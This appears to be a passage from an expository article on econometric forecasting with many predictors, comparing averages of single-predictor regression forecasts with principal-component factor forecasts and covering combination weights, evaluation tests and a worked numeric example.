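# Combining many single-predictor forecasts versus extracting common factors

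## Two ways to forecast from many predictors

Forecasting with many predictors is a problem in econometrics, the application of statistics to economic data. A forecaster wants to predict one quantity, such as industrial production growth over the next year or next month's stock market return, and has dozens or hundreds of other series that might help, including interest rates, housing starts, new orders, exchange rates and prices. Each may carry a little information about the target, but it is difficult to use that information without adding more noise than signal.

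A single regression on all the predictors forecasts badly when there are many of them, and two simple methods exist to avoid this problem. A *combination forecast* is the average of the forecasts from separate regressions of the target on each predictor. A *factor forecast* comes from compressing all the predictors into a few common factors (indexes that track the movements the predictors share) and running one regression on those. *Forecasting with Many Predictors* (Stock and Watson, 2006) treats these as two separate families of methods.

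### The full regression and what it costs

Write $y_{t+h}$ for the target, $h$ periods after date $t$, and $x_{1t}, \dots, x_{Nt}$ for the $N$ predictors the forecaster knows at date $t$. There are $T$ past observations. For a sense of scale, Stock and Watson (2004), in *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors*, used 131 monthly US series running from January 1959 to December 2003, so $T$ was at most 540. Quarterly data over the same years would give only 180 observations. The full regression is

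$$y_{t+h} = \alpha + \beta_1 x_{1t} + \dots + \beta_N x_{Nt} + \phi(L)y_t + u_{t+h},$$

where $\phi(L)y_t$ is shorthand for the target's own current and past values, each with a coefficient, and $u_{t+h}$ is the error.

In principle, a regression on all the predictors should forecast best. In *To Combine Forecasts or to Combine Information?*, Huang and Lee (2010) quote Engle, Granger and Kraft's 1984 statement that the best forecast comes from "combining information sets, not forecasts from information sets". A regression on one predictor is the full regression with the other coefficients set to zero, so an average of such forecasts is still a linear function of the same predictors. With the right coefficients, the full regression gives the best linear forecast, so averaging the single-predictor forecasts cannot improve on it.

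But nobody knows the right coefficients, and estimating them is expensive. Huang and Lee work out the cost in the case most favourable to the full regression, where it contains exactly the right predictors and those predictors are independent normal draws from one period to the next. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the part of the target that no predictor can explain. The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) on new data is then roughly

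$$\text{MSFE} \approx \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{N}{T}\right).$$

Each extra coefficient adds about $\sigma^2/T$ to the MSFE, however weak its predictor. This approximation is good only when $N$ is small relative to $T$. Under the same assumptions, the exact increase over $\sigma^2$ is $\sigma^2 N/(T-N-1)$, which grows rapidly as $N$ approaches $T$. With thirty years of monthly data ($T = 360$), ten predictors raise the MSFE about 3% above $\sigma^2$, 131 predictors raise it 57%, and 300 predictors make it about six times $\sigma^2$.

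If the 131 predictors together explain a fifth of the target's variance, always forecasting the target's average would give an MSFE of about $1.25\sigma^2$. The full regression would do worse, with an MSFE of $1.57\sigma^2$, even though it leaves out nothing relevant. Once $N$ exceeds $T$, least squares has no unique solution. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly, and they give different forecasts.

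Real data support this. In Stock and Watson's comparison, which used 131 series and forecast nine US series from mid-1974 to the end of 2003, the full regression's MSFE was often two or three times that of a simple average of single-predictor forecasts. On average, the regression's forecasts varied more than the series being predicted.

The traditional approach is to pick a few good predictors, but the forecast then depends on which ones are picked. A forecaster who wants a measure of economic activity to predict inflation could use the unemployment rate, capacity utilization or the output gap, and has no obvious reason to prefer one. Stock and Watson calculate that with 130 predictors, a computer estimating a thousand models a second would need about $4 \times 10^{28}$ years to try every subset.

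### Averaging single-predictor forecasts

The combination forecast keeps every predictor but never puts two of them in the same regression.

1. For each predictor $i$, estimate by least squares on past data
$$y_{t+h} = \alpha_i + \beta_i x_{it} + \phi_i(L)y_t + u_{i,t+h}.$$
2. Put in the latest values to get that predictor's forecast, the *single-predictor forecast*:
$$\hat y^{(i)}_{T+h} = \hat\alpha_i + \hat\beta_i x_{iT} + \hat\phi_i(L)y_T.$$
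3. Take a weighted average:
$$\hat y^{\,comb}_{T+h} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \hat y^{(i)}_{T+h}.$$

The simplest choice is $w_i = 1/N$, the *mean combination*, though a forecaster can also use the median or give more weight to predictors that have forecast better in the past. Some versions add several lags of the predictor to each regression, and some leave out the target's own past values. Each regression has only a few coefficients, so its estimation error is small. But it leaves out the other $N-1$ predictors, so $\hat\beta_i$ picks up part of the effect of other variables correlated with $x_i$.

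The idea of averaging is much older than the many-predictor problem. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) traces it to Laplace, who in 1818 considered combining two estimates of a regression coefficient, and to a 1924 psychology experiment in which Gordon averaged people's orderings of objects by weight and got a better ordering than the typical person's. Forecasters usually date the forecasting literature on combination from work by Reid and from *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969). Bates and Granger weighted two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers according to their past errors and found that the composite could have a lower mean squared error than either set. By 1989 the field had produced more than 200 works, and simple averages had often done about as well as elaborate weighting.

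Those early studies mostly combined a few forecasts from rival methods or experts, where the forecaster might not know what had gone into each. With many predictors, as Huang and Lee point out, the forecaster has all the underlying data and could pool it, so averaging the forecasts is a choice.

### Extracting common factors

The factor forecast stays closer to the advice of Engle and co-authors, since it combines information rather than forecasts. It rests on a model of the predictors themselves:

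$$x_{it} = \lambda_i' F_t + e_{it}.$$

Here $F_t$ is a short list of $r$ common factors, $\lambda_i$ holds predictor $i$'s *loadings* (how strongly it responds to each factor), and $e_{it}$ is movement specific to that predictor. In macroeconomics the natural candidate for a factor is the business cycle, which moves output, employment and sales together. Sargent and Sims formalized this old idea in a statistical model in 1977, but the early applications used only a few series. Stock and Watson (2002), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, applied the idea to 215 monthly US series, and their procedure has become standard.

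1. Transform each predictor so that it has no trend, usually by taking growth rates or differences, and then rescale it to mean zero and variance one. Without the rescaling, the most volatile series would dominate the factors.
2. Estimate the factors by principal components, that is, choose the factors and loadings that leave the least unexplained variation across all predictors and dates:
$$\min_{F,\Lambda}\ \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(x_{it}-\lambda_i'F_t\right)^2 \quad \text{subject to } \Lambda'\Lambda/N = I_r.$$
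3. Regress the target on the estimated factors, a constant and the target's own past:
$$y_{t+h} = \alpha + \gamma'\hat F_t + \phi(L)y_t + u_{t+h}.$$
4. Put in the latest values:
$$\hat y^{\,fac}_{T+h} = \hat\alpha + \hat\gamma'\hat F_T + \hat\phi(L)y_T.$$

The minimization in the second step has an exact solution. If $X$ is the table of data with $T$ rows and $N$ columns, the loadings are $\sqrt N$ times the eigenvectors of $X'X$ for its $r$ largest eigenvalues, and the factors are $\hat F_t = \hat\Lambda'X_t/N$. Each estimated factor is a weighted average of the predictors, and the predictors that move most closely with the rest get the heaviest weights. The computation works just as well when $N$ is larger than $T$.

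Stock and Watson, in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, give an intuition for why this works. If the loadings were known, the error in the estimated factors would essentially be the average of $\lambda_i e_{it}$ over all predictors. Because the $e_{it}$ are mostly unrelated to one another, they cancel as $N$ grows. Adding predictors therefore improves the factor estimates, whereas it makes the estimates in the full regression worse. Under suitable conditions, as $N$ and $T$ both grow, the factor forecast converges to the one a forecaster would make knowing the true factors.

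### Choosing the number of factors

One approach uses the target variable to choose the number of factors. In their diffusion-index study, Stock and Watson tried from one to twelve factors in the forecasting regression and chose among them with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula that rewards fit and penalizes each extra coefficient. In most cases one or two factors were enough to forecast well. Forecasters also commonly fix the number in advance, say at three.

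The other approach looks only at the predictors. Bai and Ng (2002), in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*, choose the $k$ that minimizes a criterion such as

$$IC_{p2}(k) = \ln V(k) + k\,\frac{N+T}{NT}\,\ln\min(N,T),$$

where $V(k)$ is the average squared variation in the predictors that $k$ factors leave unexplained. With 131 predictors and 360 months the penalty is about 0.051 per factor, so a further factor has to cut the unexplained variation by about 5% to earn its place. The usual criteria have penalties that depend on $T$ alone or $N$ alone. That is not enough here, because the factors are themselves estimates whose accuracy depends on both.

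Bai and Ng checked this on simulated data with five true factors, 100 predictors and 60 periods. Their criterion chose 4.94 factors on average over 1,000 runs, while the Akaike criterion, with its ordinary time-series penalty, always chose the maximum allowed, eight. With only 20 predictors and 100 periods, their criterion averaged only 3.79. Greenaway-McGrevy, Han and Sul (2009), in *Estimating the Number of Common Factors in Serially Dependent Approximate Factor Models*, show that the Bai-Ng criteria find too many factors when each period's values depend strongly on the last period's, which is common in economic data. Choi and Jeong, in *Model selection for factor analysis*, compared old and new criteria in extensive simulations, could not identify a best one, and advise looking at several.

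A deeper problem, which no criterion of this kind can fix, is that the number of factors in the data can differ from the number worth using in a forecast. As Bai and Ng note, a factor can move most of the predictors and still have no power to forecast a particular target.

### Judging forecasts out of sample

Adding a predictor to a regression never worsens its fit to the data used to estimate it, so in-sample fit is a poor guide to forecasting. Researchers instead run a *backtest*: they replay history and let each forecast use only data up to its own date. In the diffusion-index study the first forecast date was January 1970. Stock and Watson standardized the data, extracted the factors, chose the model and estimated the coefficients from data ending that month, then moved forward a month and did it all again. (One departure from real life remained. They used the revised figures available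 in May 1999, not the ones forecasters had at the time.)

A *recursive* backtest lets the estimation sample grow as it moves forward. A *rolling* backtest keeps only the most recent data, say 120 months, which helps if the true coefficients drift but leaves less data to estimate them. In the 131-series comparison, the recursive forecasts were more accurate on average for every method. With the rolling window, 120 months were too few for a regression on 131 predictors ($N > T$), so for several methods Stock and Watson had to draw 60 predictors at random.

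The usual score is the *MSFE ratio*, a method's mean squared forecast error divided by a benchmark's over the same dates. Below 1, the method did better. Studies of asset returns often report the *out-of-sample R-squared* instead,

$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSFE of the method}}{\text{MSFE of the benchmark}},$$

so a ratio of 0.96 is an $R^2_{OS}$ of 4%, and a negative value means the method lost.

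For returns, the benchmark is normally the *historical mean*, which forecasts that the next return will equal the average of past returns. For macroeconomic series, it is normally an *autoregression*, a regression of the target on its own past values. Neither score means much unless the reader knows the benchmark. In the 131-series comparison, for example, the benchmark is the mean combination, and the autoregression's ratio for personal income one month ahead is 1.04. With the autoregression as the benchmark instead, the mean combination's ratio is about 0.96.

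### Testing against a smaller model

A ratio slightly below or above 1 may be due to chance, so researchers want a significance test. The ordinary test of whether the average difference in squared errors is zero is misleading in the comparison that matters most here, because the benchmark is *nested* in the larger model. The historical mean is a single-predictor regression with $\beta_i$ set to zero, and an autoregression is a factor regression with $\gamma$ set to zero. If the extra predictors are useless, the larger model still has to estimate their coefficients, and the estimates are not quite zero, which adds noise to its forecasts. It should then be expected to have larger squared errors than the benchmark, so equal errors are already evidence in favour of the larger model.

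Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for this. Let $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ be the forecasts of the small and large models, and $\hat e_1$ and $\hat e_2$ their errors. Algebra gives

$$\hat e_1^2 - \hat e_2^2 = -2\hat e_1(\hat y_1 - \hat y_2) - (\hat y_1 - \hat y_2)^2.$$

If the small model is true, its errors are unpredictable and the first term on the right averages roughly zero. The second term is never positive, and it is the noise penalty. Clark and West add it back and compute, for every forecast date,

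$$\hat f = \hat e_1^2 - \left[\hat e_2^2 - (\hat y_1 - \hat y_2)^2\right].$$

They then test whether the average of $\hat f$ is above zero, using a one-sided t-test with critical values of 1.282 at the 10% level and 1.645 at the 5% level. For forecasts more than one period ahead, the standard error must allow for overlapping errors. In 48 sets of simulations where the small model was true, a nominal 10% test without the correction typically rejected less than 1% of the time, so it would rarely detect a useful predictor. The corrected test typically rejected about 8% of the time.

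The test can reject the benchmark even when the larger model forecasts less accurately. Suppose the benchmark's MSFE is 1.00, the larger model's is 1.01, and the noise term is 0.03. The adjusted difference is then 1.00 − (1.01 − 0.03) = 0.02, and with enough data the test will reject. That is evidence that the extra predictors belong in the true model, but using the larger model would still have produced slightly worse forecasts.

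The algebra of Clark and West's test holds for any pair of forecasts, but its critical values come from theory for nested linear models estimated by least squares. That theory does not cover combination forecasts, which average the forecasts from many such regressions, or factor forecasts, which use regressors that are themselves estimates. The critical values are therefore approximate for both methods.

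## How to combine single-predictor forecasts

A combination forecast needs weights, and $1/N$ is only the simplest choice. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review fifty years of alternatives. Nearly all of them build on one piece of algebra. If the weights add up to one, the error of the combination is the same weighted average of the individual errors, so its MSFE is

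$$\text{MSFE}_{comb} = \sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{j=1}^N w_i w_j \sigma_{ij} = w'\Sigma w,$$

where $\Sigma$ is an $N \times N$ table with each forecast's mean squared error on the diagonal and the average product of two forecasts' errors everywhere else. A forecaster who knew $\Sigma$ could simply calculate the best weights. In practice it has to come from past errors, and the schemes differ mainly in how much of it they try to estimate.

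### Mean, median and trimmed mean

The mean, median and trimmed mean combine forecasts without estimating any weights. The median takes the middle forecast on each date, and the trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. Both protect against an extreme forecast, which a single-predictor regression can easily produce when its predictor jumps outside its past range.

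Studies disagree on whether the mean, median or trimmed mean is best. Wang and colleagues cite one study that found no significant difference between the mean and median, another that favoured the mean and a third that favoured the median. Trimming seems to help most when the forecasts disagree widely.

### Weights from past errors

The next step up gives more weight to forecasts that have done well. Let $e_{i,s}$ be the error of forecast $i$ for date $s$. The *discounted-error* weights are

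$$w_i = \frac{m_i^{-1}}{\sum_{j} m_j^{-1}}, \qquad m_i = \sum_{s} \delta^{\,T-s} e_{i,s}^2, \qquad 0<\delta\le 1.$$

With $\delta = 1$ every past error counts equally, and with a smaller $\delta$ older errors count less. The method requires $N$ estimates, one for each forecast, and treats the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ as zero. Bates and Granger suggested ignoring these entries in 1969 because forecasters estimate correlations poorly, and later comparisons with more series and more forecasts supported their suggestion.

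Bates and Granger's *optimal weights* use the whole of $\Sigma$. Minimizing $w'\Sigma w$ subject to the weights adding up to one gives

$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. For two forecasts, the first one's weight is $(\sigma_{22}-\sigma_{12})/(\sigma_{11}+\sigma_{22}-2\sigma_{12})$, which is negative when $\sigma_{12}$ exceeds $\sigma_{22}$. That happens when the first forecast makes the same mistakes as the second, only bigger.

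These weights are optimal only if $\Sigma$ is known. $\Sigma$ has $N(N+1)/2$ distinct entries, or 8,646 for 131 predictors, and its estimate has no inverse when there are fewer past errors per forecast than forecasts.

Granger and Ramanathan pointed out in 1984 that a forecaster can get weights by regressing the past values of the target on the past forecasts. They considered three versions:

$$y_{t+h} = \sum_i w_i \hat y^{(i)}_{t+h} + \varepsilon_{t+h}, \quad \text{with } \textstyle\sum_i w_i = 1,$$

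$$y_{t+h} = \sum_i w_i \hat y^{(i)}_{t+h} + \varepsilon_{t+h},$$

$$y_{t+h} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i \hat y^{(i)}_{t+h} + \varepsilon_{t+h}.$$

The version whose weights must add up to one reproduces the Bates-Granger weights exactly. Granger and Ramanathan preferred the version with a constant and free weights because the constant removes any bias in the forecasts.

Least-squares weights come from regressing the target on all the forecasts and a constant. If the single-predictor regressions leave out the target's own past and their slopes stay fixed, each forecast is a constant plus a multiple of one predictor. The combining regression then gives the same fit and forecasts as regressing the target on all the predictors at once, and it brings back all the estimation error that averaging was meant to avoid. In practice the slopes change a little as data arrive, so the match is only approximate,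 but Chan, Stock and Watson found in 1999 that least-squares weights perform very poorly when there are many forecasts. Forcing the weights to be non-negative helps, and some forecasters first compress the forecasts into a few principal components.

### The hold-out period

Estimating weights from past errors uses up data, because the errors should come from forecasts of observations that the regressions had not seen. In *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, Lee and Seregina (2023) use half of each simulated sample to fit the forecasting models, a quarter to estimate the weights and a quarter to test the result. With 360 months of data, that leaves 90 errors per forecast for estimating the weights.

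Long horizons leave less information for evaluating forecasts. A forecaster who predicts growth over the next 12 months learns each error only a year later, so a 60-month hold-out yields 49 errors. Neighbouring errors share 11 of their 12 months, and the 49 errors cover only five non-overlapping years.

In live use, the forecaster can re-estimate the slopes on the full sample before making the final forecast, so the hold-out doesn't reduce the data used to estimate them. The weights, however, are based on a short record of forecasts from regressions that had less data than the current ones. In a backtest, the hold-out also delays the method's first forecast, whereas the mean combination can start as soon as the regressions can.

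### Weights from in-sample fit

Bayesian model averaging avoids the hold-out by weighting each regression by the probability that it is the right one, given the data. The usual approximation needs only each regression's BIC:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-\tfrac12 \Delta_i)}{\sum_j \exp(-\tfrac12\Delta_j)}, \qquad \Delta_i = \text{BIC}_i - \min_j \text{BIC}_j.$$

Single-predictor regressions with the same number of lags have the same number of coefficients, so the penalties cancel and $w_i$ is proportional to $\text{RSS}_i^{-T/2}$, where $\text{RSS}_i$ is regression $i$'s sum of squared residuals.

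The exponent makes these weights very sensitive to small differences in fit. With 360 months of data, a regression whose RSS is 1% higher than the best regression's gets about a sixth of the best one's weight, and one whose RSS is 5% higher gets about 1/6,500. Discounted-error weights would be nearly equal for all three regressions. So with a long sample, Bayesian averaging over single-predictor regressions comes close to picking one predictor, even when the difference in fit is due to luck.

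### Shrinking weights towards equality

A compromise is to estimate the weights and then pull them towards $1/N$:

$$w_i = \kappa\,\hat w_i + (1-\kappa)\frac1N, \qquad 0\le\kappa\le1.$$

Here $\hat w_i$ is the estimated weight. At $\kappa = 0$ the formula gives the mean combination, and at $\kappa = 1$ it leaves the estimated weights unchanged. The forecaster can fix $\kappa$ in advance or estimate it, as Diebold and Pauly did in 1990. Elliott (2011) notes in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* that their method applies the same $\kappa$ to every forecast, so it cannot shrink some weights more than others. Diebold and Shin's 2019 procedure first sets some weights to zero and then shrinks the rest towards equality.

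### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict industrial production growth over the next year, in percent, from three single-predictor forecasts. The table gives each forecast's errors (actual minus forecast) over the past four years and its value for next year. All the numbers are invented.

| | New orders | Housing starts | Interest-rate spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, year 1 (oldest) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
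| Error, year 2 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Error, year 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Error, year 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Forecast for next year | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The mean combination is $(2.0+4.0+1.0)/3 = 2.33$.

The discounted-error weights in this example use $\delta = 0.9$. The discounted sum for new orders is $0.729(1) + 0.81(4) + 0.9(1) + 1(1) = 5.87$. The sums for housing starts and the spread are 11.11 and 8.63. The inverses of the three sums, rescaled to add up to one, give weights of 0.45, 0.24 and 0.31, and the combined forecast is 2.17.

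The optimal weights also use the products of errors. The sums of squared errors are 7 for new orders, 14 for housing starts and 10 for the spread. The sums of products are 9 for new orders and housing starts, 5 for new orders and the spread, and 6 for housing starts and the spread. The formula gives new orders a weight of 1.4, housing starts −0.6 and the spread 0.2. Housing starts gets a negative weight because its errors mostly have the same sign as those of new orders but are larger, so subtracting some of its forecast cancels part of the shared error. The combined forecast is 0.6, lower than any of the three individual forecasts.

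Shrinking these weights with $\kappa = 0.25$ gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and a forecast of 1.9.

| Scheme | Weights | Forecast | Forecast if the last housing error had been 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Discounted errors | 0.45, 0.24, 0.31 | 2.17 | 2.13 |
| Optimal | 1.40, −0.60, 0.20 | 0.60 | −1.29 |
| Optimal, shrunk | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 1.90 | 1.43 |

The last column shows the forecasts if one of the twelve past errors had been one point different. The discounted-error forecast barely changes, while the optimal forecast goes from slow growth to a contraction. Over the four past years, the optimal weights would have had an MSFE of 1.35, against 1.97 for the mean, so a forecaster relying on past performance would choose them. But they depend on six entries of $\Sigma$ estimated from four years of errors.

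### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Simple averages often forecast better than weights that should in theory beat them. Stock and Watson named this the *forecast combination puzzle* in a 2004 study of seven countries. *Forecast Combinations* (Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann, 2010) reports the same pattern in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly poll of economists. For 14 US series from 1989 to 2006, equal weights seemed to work better than inverse-MSFE or BIC-type weights.

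The simple mean of many forecasts often beats a combination with estimated weights, and the usual explanation is estimation error. Smith and Wallis argue in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2009) that when the best weights are close to equal, estimating them brings almost no benefit and adds noise, so we should expect the mean to forecast better.

Claeskens, Magnus, Vasnev and Wang gave a theoretical version in 2016. Textbook derivations treat the weights as fixed numbers, but estimated weights are random. If each forecast is unbiased, the combination's average error is $\sum_i \text{cov}(\hat w_i, e_i)$, where $e_i$ is the error in the forecast being made. This sum is zero when the weights are fixed but may not be when they are estimated, so a combination of unbiased forecasts can be biased, and its variance can be higher too. However, Wang and colleagues cite work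 by Zischke and co-authors (2022), which found that in large samples the variability in a combination's performance comes entirely from estimating the underlying models, not the weights. Large samples are rarely available for estimating the weights on many forecasts.

For estimation error to explain the puzzle, the gains from optimal weights must also be small. Elliott showed that equal weights are optimal, and the gains therefore zero, if and only if every row of $\Sigma$ has the same sum. If each row adds up to $\lambda$, then $\Sigma\mathbf 1 = \lambda\mathbf 1$, so $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1 = \mathbf 1/\lambda$, and the formula for the optimal weights reduces to $1/N$. Hsiao and Wan (2014) covered the special case in which all forecasts are equally accurate and every pair of errors is equally correlated. Elliott's condition is much broader. With four equally accurate forecasts, for instance,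 the correlations can differ as long as each forecast has the same set of correlations with the other three.

He then asked how much higher the mean's MSFE can be than that of the optimal combination when the condition fails. He assumed equally accurate forecasts, no negative correlations and no negative weights. With three forecasts, the worst case is when two have uncorrelated errors and the third's error has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. If each error has variance 1, averaging all three gives an MSFE of 5/9. The optimal choice is to average only the two with uncorrelated errors, which gives 1/2, so the mean's MSFE is 11% higher. With four forecasts, it can be at most 25% higher.

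Real forecasts are usually far from this worst case because their errors tend to go in the same direction. Among 1,229 pairs of forecasters of US real GDP in the same survey, Elliott found one with negatively correlated errors and few with a correlation below 0.4. If the errors of the first two forecasts in the three-forecast case have a correlation of 0.4 instead of zero, the loss falls from 11% to under 5%.

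Estimating the weights offsets this small gain by raising the MSFE by a fraction of roughly $(N-1)/T$, where $T$ is now the number of past errors. Elliott checked this by simulating four forecasts 10,000 times per design, with 40 errors for estimating the weights and 40 for testing. The predicted increase is 3/40, or 7.5%. Where equal weights were optimal, the mean's MSFE was 7% lower than that of the estimated weights. Where the optimal weights had a true advantage of 12.5%, the mean did only 5% worse than the estimated weights, and where the advantage was 20%, it did 12% worse. In each case, estimation error worsened the estimated weights' performance relative to the mean by about 7.5 points.

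The same thing happened with the survey forecasts. Elliott formed 9,015 groups of three forecasters, estimated the optimal weights on the first two-thirds of each group's record and tested them on the rest. The mean combination was more accurate than the one with estimated weights in 64% of the groups.

Estimating the weights adds far more error with a hundred or more single-predictor forecasts, as it does in the full regression. For 131 forecasts and 180 past errors, the approximation gives a 72% increase in MSFE, and the true increase would be several times larger. The potential gain from optimal weights over the mean can also grow with $N$. Elliott found configurations of ten forecasts in which the mean's MSFE is more than double the optimum, but they require four forecasts with entirely uncorrelated errors, which he considered unlikely.

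Another explanation is that the best forecast keeps changing. If relationships in the economy shift, weights based on past accuracy become outdated. Aiolfi and colleagues simulated economies with and without such shifts and found that the shifts brought their results only modestly closer to those from real data, so instability is at most part of the explanation.

### When one forecast is clearly better

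The mean combination does badly when most of the predictors are useless. Suppose the target is $y = x_1 + u$, where $x_1$ has variance 1 and $u$ is unforecastable with variance 4. The forecaster has ten uncorrelated predictors, $x_1$ and nine that are unrelated to the target. Ignoring estimation error, the forecast from $x_1$ has an MSFE of 4, and the other nine forecasts equal the target's mean and have an MSFE of 5. The mean combination puts a coefficient of only 0.1 on $x_1$, so its MSFE is $4 + 0.9^2 = 4.81$, which is 19% of the possible improvement from 5 to 4.

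Discounted-error weights hardly help. Even the good forecast's error is mostly $u$, so its MSFE is only a fifth lower than the others', and its weight rises only from 0.10 to 0.12. The combination's MSFE is 4.77. BIC weights do much better because, with 100 observations, a one-fifth gap in MSFE puts over 99.9% of the weight on $x_1$. Concentrating the weight this way helps here, but it is risky when predictors fit about equally well.

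Something similar happens in real data. Aiolfi and colleagues expect the puzzle to disappear when poor forecasts dominate the pool. In their study, the average survey forecast beat every time-series model for 36 of 56 pairs of variable and horizon. But one quarter ahead, a single nonlinear autoregression was the most accurate method for 8 of the 14 series.

A forecaster who suspects that only some forecasts in the pool are good can average a subset. Elliott proposes computing the average of every subset of two or more forecasts and using the one with the smallest past error. This lets the forecaster drop bad forecasts without estimating weights for the good ones. In his groups of three forecasters, subset averaging was the worst of three methods only 12% of the time, against 29% for the mean and 59% for the estimated optimal weights. But it was also the best less often than the mean (27%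 against 45%), so it is more useful for avoiding the worst result than for getting the best one. It is also impractical for large pools, since 131 forecasts have about $2.7 \times 10^{39}$ subsets.

### Allowing for shared errors

Forecasters who use the same public information tend to make the same mistakes, and combining their forecasts may remove some of those mistakes. Unforeseeable news adds the same amount to every forecast's error, so no weights that add up to one can cancel it. But a misjudged business cycle may affect some forecasts more than others. If it adds 1 point to one forecast's error and 2 points to another's, weights of 2 and −1 cancel its effect.

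*Learning from Forecast Errors* (Lee and Seregina, 2021) uses this idea to build weights. It applies the factor model to the forecast errors $e_t$ instead of the predictors, so that $e_t = Bf_t + \varepsilon_t$, where $f_t$ are the shared errors, $B$ the loadings and $\varepsilon_t$ the remainder.

1. Estimate $f_t$ and $B$ from past forecast errors by principal components.
2. Estimate the inverse of the covariance matrix of $\varepsilon_t$, using a penalty that sets many of its entries to zero.
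3. Combine the two parts into an estimate of $\Sigma^{-1}$.
4. Put that into the Bates-Granger formula.

Lee and Seregina remove the errors that forecasts share before estimating the inverse covariance matrix. Standard methods for estimating a large matrix of this kind assume that most of its entries are zero, but shared errors link every pair of forecasts and make that assumption false.

They tested the method on seven monthly US series from January 1960 to July 2020, forecasting one to four months ahead with 120 models and a rolling window of 120 months. The models were autoregressions with up to nine factors, not single-predictor regressions. The main version's MSFE relative to equal weights was 0.45 for industrial production one month ahead and 0.20 four months ahead. For consumer prices, the ratios were 0.85 and 0.43. The main version did worse than equal weights in some cases, with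 ratios of 1.37 for consumption one month ahead and 1.25 for the M1 money stock two months ahead, although a variant that estimates the inverse matrix differently beat equal weights in both.

Gains that large are a reason to doubt the benchmark. The MSFE of equal weights for average monthly consumption growth was 28 times as high four months ahead as one month ahead, although growth averaged over more months normally varies less. A few models with many coefficients probably produced extreme forecasts that distorted the mean. A median or trimmed mean would have been harder to beat, but Lee and Seregina reported neither. They also did not report a plain autoregression.

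Lee and Seregina (2023) let the weights change after structural breaks and used the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, with data from 1999 to early 2023. They combined 59 forecasts of GDP growth, 56 of inflation and 45 of unemployment, two quarters ahead. For all three series, methods that removed the shared errors did better than those that did not, but removing them without the penalty that sets entries to zero gave weights that were among the worst. Allowing for breaks helped with growth and inflation, which the financial crisis and the pandemic disrupted, but not with unemployment.

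### Correcting the combination's own errors

Another approach leaves the weights alone and looks at whether the combination's errors are predictable. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, went back to Bates and Granger's airline example. The two original forecasts had MSFEs of 196 and 188, and their average had 150. But the errors of that average had an autocorrelation of about 0.54, so a month in which it was too low tended to follow another. Liu and Vasnev add part of the last error to the next forecast:

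$$\hat y^{\,corr}_{t+1} = \hat y^{\,comb}_{t+1} + \gamma\, e^{comb}_{t}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$ the MSFE fell to 103, a bigger improvement than the one from averaging.

If the errors have a constant variance and autocorrelation $\rho$, the correction multiplies the MSFE by $1 + \gamma^2 - 2\gamma\rho$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ this factor is $1.25 - \rho$, so the correction lowers the MSFE only when $\rho$ is above 0.25. For the airline data the formula predicts a ratio of 0.71, and the actual ratio was 0.69.

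Liu and Vasnev then corrected the average of one-quarter-ahead US survey forecasts from 1969 to mid-2025, excluding the pandemic years 2020 to 2022. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the MSFE ratio against the uncorrected average was about 0.74 for unemployment and 0.72 for real GDP and industrial production. The correction did not improve forecasts of consumer prices, for which the data start in 1981. With the pandemic years included, it made unemployment forecasts worse because it carried huge errors into the next quarter.

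The equal-weighted mean was more accurate than optimal weights both before and after the correction, in a test with six forecasters of unemployment from 2006 to 2019. Before the correction, the MSFE of optimal weights was 3% above the mean's. After it, the MSFE was 0.59 for optimal weights and 0.51 for the mean, both as ratios to the uncorrected mean's MSFE.

When economists answer the survey, the statistical agencies have not yet published that quarter's figures, so nobody can know the error that the correction uses. Liu and Vasnev repeated the exercise with the latest error a forecaster would have known, and the gains mostly disappeared. At the best value of $\gamma$, the root mean squared error fell by about 1% for unemployment and did not improve for the other three series. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the correction raised the error for all four series by 6% to 15%. Replacing the missing figure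 with the survey's own estimate of the current quarter recovered part of the gain for unemployment, about 5%. For a forecast 12 months ahead, the latest known error comes from a forecast made at least a year earlier, and in the survey data the correction helped little four quarters ahead even when the errors were assumed known.

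## What each method does to the predictors

A combination forecast puts weights on single-predictor forecasts. Each of those forecasts is a linear function of its predictor, so the combination also puts weights on the predictors. The mean combination and the factor forecast are therefore both linear functions of all the predictors, and they differ only in how they set the slopes.

### The combination as one index

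Start with regressions that leave out the target's own past. A least-squares line with a constant always passes through the averages of the two variables, so $\hat\alpha_i = \bar y - \hat\beta_i\bar x_i$ and the forecast from predictor $i$ is

$$\hat y^{(i)}_{T+h} = \bar y + \hat\beta_i\,(x_{iT}-\bar x_i).$$

If all the regressions use the same dates, $\bar y$ is the same in each of them, and averaging the $N$ forecasts gives

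$$\hat y^{\,comb}_{T+h} = \bar y + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \hat\beta_i\,(x_{iT}-\bar x_i).$$

The mean combination forecast is the target's past average plus a single weighted sum, or *index*, of the predictors. Each predictor enters the index as its current distance from its average, weighted by $1/N$ times its *own slope* (the slope from regressing the target on that predictor alone).

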